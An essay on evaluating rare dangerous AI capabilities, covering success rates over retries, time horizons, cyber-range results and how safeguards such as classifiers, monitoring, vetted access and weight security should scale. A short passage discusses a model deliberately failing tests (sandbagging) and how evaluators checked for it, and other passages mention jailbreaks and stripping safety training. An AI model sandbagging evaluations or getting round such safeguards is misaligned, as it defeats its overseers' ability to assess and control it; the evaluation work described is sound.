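| Uncertainty | Task A's true rate is probably between 2% and 11% |
| Results for several numbers of attempts | Task A: 5% with one attempt, 42% with 10, 97% with 50 |
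| Cost per success | $40 per run, so $800 per success on task A |
| The check | A program confirms each success, and a user could run the same program |
| Near misses and reasons for failure | On task A, 30 failed runs reached the last step, and 24 of those ran out of computing budget |
| Elicitation | Two engineers spent three weeks trying different tools and prompts on a version that rarely refuses |

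The average over the three tasks is 34%, which doesn't represent any of them well. The near misses may be the most worrying result. If those 24 runs stopped at the last step only because the budget ran out, a user willing to pay more might succeed in as many as 29 runs out of 100 instead of five. If the model had instead misunderstood the target, a larger budget would probably make little difference.

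METR, a nonprofit, publishes much of this for its software tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new models, shows the success rate on each task and links to the raw data. METR first tries different tools on a small practice set, then runs every task in a larger set six times. Reviewers check whether the model had enough computing budget and whether any apparent successes were cheating. About 1,000 runs in total are enough for a good average, but a model that fails a particular task six times could still have a 39% success rate on it.

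AISI reports successes, attempts and costs for its simulated networks. Thesis9 gives a median of $429 per success for GPT-6 Astra, about two and a half times the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models succeeded in every run they completed, so there are no costs from failed runs to add.

Developers' system cards vary more. OpenAI's headline score on ExploitBench requires only one success in five attempts, so it gives the same result for a model that succeeds once in five tries as for one that always succeeds. A model that fails all five attempts could still have a success rate of 45%. OpenAI's separate results for one and four attempts on another test are more informative. Anthropic's counts of joint passes are too, although they are very uncertain because they come from only ten test cases.

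### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's time horizon combines reliability and task length. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model would succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter, because models do better on shorter tasks. METR finds both by fitting a curve to a model's results, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / T)^b)

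Here t is the time the expert needs, T is the 50% horizon, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts (tdo, 2025), gives its 80% horizon as only 25 minutes. These figures imply that b is about 0.8. The same curve puts GPT-5's 20% horizon at about 12.5 hours and its 5% horizon at about 85 hours, although the 5% figure is far beyond the task lengths METR could test well. An employer who needs 80% reliability could use GPT-5 for 25-minute tasks, while someone satisfied with one success in five could try tasks 30 times as long. A threshold based on task length therefore has to specify a success rate.

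A wide gap between the horizons means that success falls off slowly, so the model sometimes completes tasks much longer than those it can do reliably. The gap doesn't show whether retrying would help. METR found that on tasks that take experts 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If those patterns held over many more runs, retrying could raise the share of tasks solved from about half to about two-thirds, but no further.

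METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score 99%.

Time horizons are uncertain even at a 50% success rate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. The range is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

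Equal multiples of task length may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Lengthening a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls within the 2-to-30-minute range, where a small improvement in a model can greatly lengthen its horizon.

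METR has since introduced harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models had reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is still as wide as it was for GPT-5, the 80% horizon would need about two and a half doublings, or about nine months, to reach today's 50% horizon. The best models would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks they complete half the time today.

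Models may be much less reliable in ordinary work than on METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and clear criteria for success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. If a fifth of them were, no model could reach an 80% success rate, however short the tasks.

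Naam's comparison is good evidence that a long horizon on a benchmark doesn't necessarily mean dependable work in messy conditions. It is weaker evidence that a model is safe, because an attacker who can retry may not need a success rate anywhere near 80%.

### From rare success to routine success

AISI's simulated networks show how quickly a success rate can change.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Network | Successful runs |
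|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones is the 32-step attack on a small company, whose network the AI Security Institute (AISI) describes as weakly defended. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, and no earlier model had completed it, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. In both exercises, AISI tested whether a model could complete a known attack. Zero Energy is considerably harder. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a network that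 had gone through a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in.

Some of the differences in the table could be due to chance. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and nine of their 20 runs on The Last Ones succeeded, the newer version would get at least six of those nine successes about 18% of the time. The news report on Mythos gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 three successes in ten attempts on this network, while Digital Watch gives it two, but a difference of one run is little evidence about the model.

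The change on Zero Energy is much too large to explain this way. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true rate of at least 78%, using the same method as for the failures. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every run, in July, and published the system card for Astra, which succeeded in every run, about two months later in early September. No tested model succeeded only sometimes, so a developer waiting for occasional successes on this network as a warning would not have seen any.

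GPT-5.6 Sol may have been closer to success than its score suggests. AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more compute or different prompts. If it was given 12 attempts, as each Astra model was, its true success rate could still have been as high as 22%.

Tests of shorter tasks gave some indication of what Sol could do, but they made the difference between the models look small. In Irregular's tests, Sol averaged 94% on short network attacks and Astra averaged 100%. Such differences compound over a long attack. A model that succeeds at each task 94% of the time would complete an attack of 50 such tasks in a row only about 5% of the time.

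The test conditions also limit what the Zero Energy results show. Thesis9 reports that a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The network also lacked a security team and was smaller than most company networks. AISI plans to test starting positions inside and outside the network separately. It has not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy, so the table does not show whether Mythos Preview would have done better or worse than Sol.

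AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and expected it to remain difficult for some time. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra solved it the first time AISI used it.

### Setting a warning below the threshold

A developer can prepare for sudden improvements by setting an early-warning score below the level it considers dangerous. The safety margin between the two has to cover the gains users might get from better tools and prompts, plus any gains the next round of training might add before the next test.

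Suppose a developer decides that a 20% success rate on some task would be dangerous. It thinks better elicitation could triple the odds of success and further training before the next test could double them. A 20% success rate means odds of 1 to 4, so the warning should come at one-sixth of those odds, or 1 to 24, which is a 4% success rate.

A lower warning score requires more runs. If a model's true success rate is 4%, ten runs would all fail about two-thirds of the time, and the developer would need 74 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. But if a single success in 74 runs counts as a warning, a model with a true success rate of only 1% would trigger it about half the time. The developer can reduce these false alarms by making more runs after the first success, though this causes a delay.

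Developers can also express the margin as a task length. If horizons double every 3.6 months and the next test is six months away, they will grow about 3.2-fold before that test. For a dangerous task that takes an expert 60 hours, the warning should therefore come when the model's horizon reaches about 19 hours. Allowing for the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found for errors in human completion times would lower this to about 8 hours. These figures assume that the dangerous task resembles METR's software tasks, which is a poor assumption for laboratory work.

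When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it focused on setting an upper limit on the risk from further development. It extended its assessment to the following six months, provided that progress did not suddenly depart from the trend. The results on Zero Energy suggest that this condition deserves a lot of attention.

A margin is useful only if the tests are hard enough to show that a model falls below the warning score. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June, and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, though it sometimes misread subtle instructions. METR had to rely partly on past trends and information from Anthropic to judge that Mythos 5 was probably unable to "fully and reliably" automate frontier research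 projects lasting several weeks. That judgment leaves open whether the model could occasionally complete such a project.

All of these methods assume that the model is trying to succeed. A model that deliberately fails some of its tests would look unreliable, and more runs might not reveal the difference because the failures would not be random. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. OpenAI's answers to a checklist also made METR more confident in its measurements. METR expected that extending this approach to more capable models would take considerable work. Counting rare successes offers some protection, because a model cannot easily fake a success that evaluators have checked properly. One success in 100 runs is evidence of the ability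 even if the 99 failures were deliberate.

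## Which safeguards fit an unreliable capability?

Suppose evaluators do all of this well and find that a model completes a dangerous task in 5 of 100 runs. The developer still has to choose safeguards, and people who accept that result can disagree widely about which ones to use.

### Four positions

The strictest position is that a developer should apply full safeguards once a determined user could get the model to succeed even once. Safeguards exist to stop the few people who would work hard to cause harm, and those people can retry, check the results and look elsewhere for whatever is missing. No developer seems to state this as a general rule, but Anthropic's recommendation for CB-1 comes close, because it concerns whether people become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The position has to assume some limit on a determined user's resources, because otherwise it would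 restrict almost every capable model.

OpenAI took nearly the opposite position on cybersecurity in 2025 by reserving its High level for models consistent enough for large operations. Safeguards burden every user, and an attacker who depends on secrecy gains little from a tool that usually fails. But waiting for dependable capability is risky because reliability can rise faster than the developer can respond, as it did on AISI's Zero Energy network.

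Safeguards could also rise gradually with expected harm, as Google DeepMind's wording of its misuse thresholds suggests. Toh and Jain (2026) argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that access should become narrower and more conditional as a system's capability, autonomy and potential for harm increase. Anthropic already grades some safeguards by task. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, the public can use that model to find software flaws, but requests to build attacks on those flaws go to a weaker model.

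Raising safeguards in small steps also weakens a company's incentive to avoid declaring a threshold crossed, because less depends on any one decision. GovAI reports Anthropic's view that its old policy created this incentive, since declaring a threshold crossed would trigger very burdensome measures or even a pause. The incentive is stronger when a capability is unreliable, because the company can always point to a failed run.

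The fourth position, precautionary activation, is to apply safeguards while the evidence is still unclear. A short run of failures can't rule out occasional success, and better evidence may arrive only after people have started using the model. Anthropic took this approach with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI did so with GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra. Precaution is compatible with any of the other positions, including OpenAI's preference for consistency.

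### From acceptable risk to a capability threshold

Anyone who grades safeguards by expected harm has to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes making that decision first and using it to help set capability thresholds. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. American aviation rules, for instance, limit the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, a developer or regulator would set such a limit, work out how a model's capabilities could lead to harm, and look for the capability level at which the estimated risk exceeds the limit.

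Suppose, for example, that a model is allowed to raise the annual chance of some catastrophe by at most 0.1 percentage points, and that one person seriously attempts to cause it every five years on average (both numbers are invented). The model can then raise that person's chance of success by at most 0.5 percentage points. If the person had almost no chance without the model, can recognize a success and can try 20 times, the success rate per try has to stay below about 0.025%. If safeguards stop nine out of ten such people, the limit rises to about 0.26%.

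Both limits are far below one in twenty, and evaluators would need about 12,000 failed runs to show that a model was below the lower limit. The limits also depend heavily on a guess about how many people will try. With two serious attempts a year instead of one every five years, the lower limit would fall to 0.0025%.

Koessler and colleagues thought that companies in 2024 were making the opposite mistake. The companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that was. This can make thresholds too strict, because people who want to cause harm may not have access to the model, or society may have improved its defenses.

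Risk estimates are hard to trust. There are few past incidents to learn from, and rare catastrophes are difficult to estimate in any field. Neither developers nor governments have all the relevant information, because developers know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence on who might attack. A developer that wants to release a model also benefits from a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, having different assessors estimate different steps of an attack so that nobody can easily bias the overall estimate.

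Even with perfect estimates, people would disagree about the limit. The acceptable annual likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion across other industries and countries. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that risk thresholds inform capability thresholds but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve. They also describe a graded system, used in many industries, in which a risk above an upper limit is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the upper and lower limits, a company has to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth.

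Developers have since adopted parts of this approach. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. The policy doesn't set a numerical limit on that risk, and GovAI notes that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose.

Numerical estimates remain very uncertain. For example, Righetti's range for the annual risk of an AI-assisted epidemic was so wide that a developer could justify quite different safeguards depending on which end they used.

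### What early restrictions cost

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model, in June 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch and sent them to a less capable model. This was only partly a precaution about the model's abilities, because Anthropic's tests had indicated that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. The company could not yet separate dangerous requests from harmless ones precisely, so it also blocked many requests that were very likely harmless. Waiting for a better filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

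A small outside test gives an idea of how wide the margin was. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports what happened when testers gave the model 15 harmless exam questions in each of eight subjects:

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
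| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

Fable 5's filter blocked 43 of the 120 questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes. An older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, answered all of them. The overall rate of 36% mostly reflects the choice of subjects, but the filter blocked all 15 high-school biology questions. Although that sample is small, a filter that blocked fewer than 82% of such questions would block all 15 less than 5% of the time.

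A backlash from AI researchers quickly followed, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Silicon Canals noted that a model marketed for science could not explain what a prion is without switching to a weaker one. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch." The opinion piece *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* warned that holding every new model to the same standard would deprive people of help with health problems and undergraduate coursework, and would hurt the search for new treatments. The filter also made Fable 5 harder to evaluate. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, testers using Anthropic's coding tool had to search its logs to find out which model had answered.

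In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the filter should block, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the filter. In its own tests, biology requests switched to the weaker model about 85% less often. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) also reported the change and noted that virology and toxicology remained off limits.

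The 85% figure does not measure the share of harmless questions that the new filter still blocks or the share of dangerous ones that it misses. Both numbers would help in judging the change. Anthropic checked that the filter would still generally catch harmful requests and dual-use research (work that could serve good or bad purposes), but did not publish a rate.

Professional biologists bear most of the remaining burden. In September, Anthropic was still sending requests about life sciences research and development to its Opus models. On one test of scientific research tasks, Opus 5 scored 29.0% and Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, so these scientists may be getting much less capable help.

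Anthropic uses vetted access. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, but with looser safeguards for approved users. In June, Anthropic promised approved biologists access to Mythos 5, and in August it announced that it had enrolled the first participants in a program developed with the US government. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a group of American organizations. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists can now apply for access to a newer model. Vetting therefore made the restrictions less burdensome, but most researchers had to wait months for it.

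Such restrictions can hinder useful research even when a model is unreliable. When Anthropic had outside laboratories test proteins that Mythos 5.1 had designed to attach to 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10–15% in the field. A drug company would welcome a tool that fails half the time, because it has to test the designs anyway. Honest scientists can retry and check results just as attackers can, and they usually have better laboratories.

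Making a filter more precise can matter as much as deciding when to switch it on. Nobody knows the real numbers, but an invented example shows how. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model can help someone cause an epidemic. If it can, leaving it unrestricted for six months adds a 0.1% chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Restricting the model for those six months saves 10 lives on average (0.1 × 0.001 × 100,000). If the restriction delays by one week a treatment that would save 1,000 lives a year, the delay leads to about 19 deaths. A narrower filter that protects just as well and delays the treatment by only a day leads to about three.

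### Building safeguards before trials show a need

In a piece for METR, an Active Site trial author distinguishes between when a developer should start building safeguards and when it needs them to work reliably. Recent classifiers for biological and chemical weapons probably took teams of engineers months to develop. If a company waits for a laboratory trial to show that novices can do dangerous work, it may have to either rush its classifier or delay its release. Building early also gives the company time to attack its own safeguards, listen to customers and reduce how many harmless requests it blocks.

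The history of Fable 5 mostly supports this argument. A few weeks of work on the filter removed most of the unnecessary blocks, and Anthropic could perhaps have done much of that work before launch. But although the company had been running classifiers against biological weapons since May 2025, its first filter for Fable 5 still blocked ordinary coursework. Experience with a narrow filter apparently did not fully prepare it for a much broader one.

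A developer can also build a filter without enforcing it. For example, the developer could run the filter in the background for a month, record which requests it would have blocked, and have biologists review a sample. Users would lose some privacy, but the filter wouldn't block any answers.

### Does low reliability weaken the case for each safeguard?

**Refusals and classifiers.** A filter is more effective when the model is less reliable. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of harmful requests at random. A user would need about 105 requests per success with a model that is right 95% of the time, and 2,000 with a model that is right 5% of the time. With the 5% model, the developer could let through 19% of harmful requests and users would still need about 105 requests per success. This is a good argument for a lighter filter, especially when a strict one would block many honest people.

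The argument fails if someone finds a jailbreak that works every time, because the 5% model then succeeds once every 20 requests on average. Anthropic therefore recommends making a strong case that safeguards are difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent". It also relies on several overlapping protections, a strategy that TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* describes as "defense in depth". Anthropic explained in 2025 that one of these protections is to pay contractors to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks.

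Developers can also charge for retries. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for biology requests that its filter blocks, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. At Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text), a 1,000-token request would cost about a cent, and 2,000 of them about $20. A charge this small would hardly discourage one determined person, but it could matter to someone sending millions of requests. Honest users also pay it when the filter blocks their requests by mistake.

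**Monitoring across attempts.** The case for monitoring is stronger when a model is unreliable, because people who misuse it have to ask more often. If a monitor flags 5% of harmful requests and its misses are independent, it has a 5% chance of catching someone who needs one request and a 64% chance of catching someone who makes 20. But the misses may not be independent, since a cover story that gets the first request past the monitor may also work for the other 19.

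Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five involved biology, according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. Intent was hard to judge because vaccine work can look much like weapons work, and Anthropic erred on the side of caution. Such cases show that monitoring catches some suspicious work, but not how much it misses or how many of the people it stops are innocent.

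Monitoring reduces users' privacy. At launch, everyone who used Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. Anthropic is now introducing a system in which business customers store this data themselves and, by default, carry out any human review.

**Vetted access.** Low reliability is a poor reason to open a dangerous capability to everyone without vetting. It can make vetted access more valuable than a general release, since trained scientists are best able to find the one good answer in twenty. The same skill makes a malicious insider more dangerous. When Anthropic began exempting some users from its classifiers in 2025, it checked their organizations' legitimacy and information security as well as their compliance with its policies.

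However, if a model is so unreliable that even experts get almost nothing dangerous from it, the burden of the paperwork may outweigh the protection. Toh and Jain would allow anonymous use of deliberately limited models and require identification only as capability rises.

**Weight security.** Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without a classifier or monitor, make as many attempts as their computers allow, and train it further. A 5% success rate is therefore less reassuring for a stolen model than for a hosted one. Some potential thieves could also check the results well. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several countries probably have active biological and chemical weapons programs.

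The right level of security still depends on how much stolen weights would add to what the thief can already do. Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft for CB-1 and roughly the fourth of RAND's security levels for CB-2, which GovAI describes as protection against theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic does not promise to reach that level on its own. An unreliable model may deserve less protection if a state could already do better with its own scientists, or if a stronger model is freely available.

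Low reliability weakens the case for delaying an open release less than the case for any other safeguard, because the developer has to judge what other people will be able to do with the model in the years after release. Users may find better prompts, connect it to new tools or train it on more data. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a large open model for less than $200. They conclude that a developer can learn little about modified versions by evaluating the original model.

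Open release has substantial benefits. People can run the model privately, adapt it to neglected languages, study it and avoid depending on a few companies. Delaying release may achieve little if tests suggest that determined users would get nothing dangerous from the model, or if equally capable open models already exist. A 5% success rate on a catastrophic task is very different from either case.

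### What a developer can take back

A company that hosts a model runs every request on its own computers, so it can add a filter, limit the number of requests, suspend an account or withdraw the model. Anthropic added a new classifier to Fable 5 after Amazon researchers found a way around the model's safeguards. According to Turner, writing for the technology site Digit, Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases.

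Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot change or delete their copies. It can publish a safer version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep using and sharing it.

Suppose a release adds 0.1 percentage points a year to the chance of a catastrophe, and the developer discovers this after six months. If the developer hosts the model and can then restrict it effectively, the total added risk is about 0.05 percentage points. If the weights are public and stay useful for five years, the total is about 0.5 percentage points, even if nobody makes the model more reliable in that time.

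This is why the METR author thinks it may be acceptable to release a hosted model and strengthen its safeguards later if a trial reveals a problem. The author's conditions are that misuse is unlikely in the meantime and that the next trial isn't too far away. The argument does not apply to a release that a developer can't reverse.

Some mistakes are irreversible even when the developer hosts the model. A new filter can't remove a dangerous answer that someone has already saved, and if someone steals the weights, the developer can no longer control how the model is used.

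### Four invented cases

In each case below, a hosted model succeeds on 5% of attempts. The last column shows how much worse a 95% success rate would be.

| Case | Result at 5% | Result at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Easy check, one success: an attacker makes 60 attempts to break into a private copy of software that many hospitals share | 95% chance of a working attack | Over 99.9% |
| Hard check, one success: a trained biologist spends a year on 12 experiments to make a dangerous pathogen | 39% chance of success | Over 99.9% |
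| Easy check, cumulative harm: a fraudster sends 1,000 messages, and each success brings in $200 | $10,000 stolen | $190,000 stolen |
| Hard check, cumulative harm: a fraudster files false insurance claims, and each rejection has a 10% chance of leading to arrest | 0.5 paid claims before arrest, on average | 190 paid claims |

The hospital software case warrants full safeguards immediately because the attacker can tell when an attempt has worked, nobody sees the failures, and greater reliability would hardly change the outcome. The developer should reserve this kind of work for vetted defenders, protect the weights and keep them private.

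The pathogen case is harder. The table assumes that the biologist succeeds in carrying out correct instructions four times out of five. A novice who succeeded only one time in five would have about an 11% chance of success over the year. The biologist's and the novice's chances over the year are both alarming if the pathogen could start an epidemic, and both depend on a success rate that is difficult to measure without dangerous experiments. Precautionary activation makes most sense here. The developer should block the most dangerous topics, watch for patterns across requests and offer vetted access early, so that the whole burden doesn't fall on honest biologists.

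Graded safeguards fit the fraudulent messages best. Full protection against state-level theft would be out of proportion to a $10,000 loss, but a million messages would bring in $10 million even if only 5% succeeded. The developer should therefore limit volume and suspend suspicious accounts, then tighten these measures if the success rate or the losses rise.

In the insurance fraud case, the developer can reasonably wait until the capability is reliable before adding stronger safeguards. The fraudster can't tell a convincing claim from a flawed one until the insurer decides, and will probably get caught before profiting much. Ordinary refusals and regular retesting should be enough while the success rate stays near 5%. At 95%, the model would be very useful to the same person, so the developer needs to notice such a jump quickly.

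If the developer wanted to publish the weights, the two fraud cases would need more caution. After publication, the developer could no longer tighten the safeguards as success rates rose, so it would have to plan for the reliability that others might reach with the model.

### Where the positions still differ

All four positions support strong safeguards for a model that can reliably help cause a catastrophe. Even someone who normally requires reliability could accept strong safeguards for the hospital software, because the finished attack would work consistently even though the model that found it is unreliable. The positions also allow light safeguards for the insurance fraud if the developer keeps testing.

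These positions differ most over the pathogen. Someone who would require dependability could point out that the biologist fails 61% of the time after a year of work. Someone who thinks one success is enough to trigger safeguards would find a 39% chance of an epidemic intolerable. Someone who grades by expected harm would need to know how many biologists would ever try, and a supporter of precaution would want to know how certain the 5% figure is.

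Better tests could settle part of this disagreement by measuring how often different users succeed and how well they recognize a correct answer, but people would still have to decide how much risk of an epidemic to accept in return for faster medical research. Developers now mostly make that choice themselves. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to make it, and Anthropic's own policy recommends that third parties judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.
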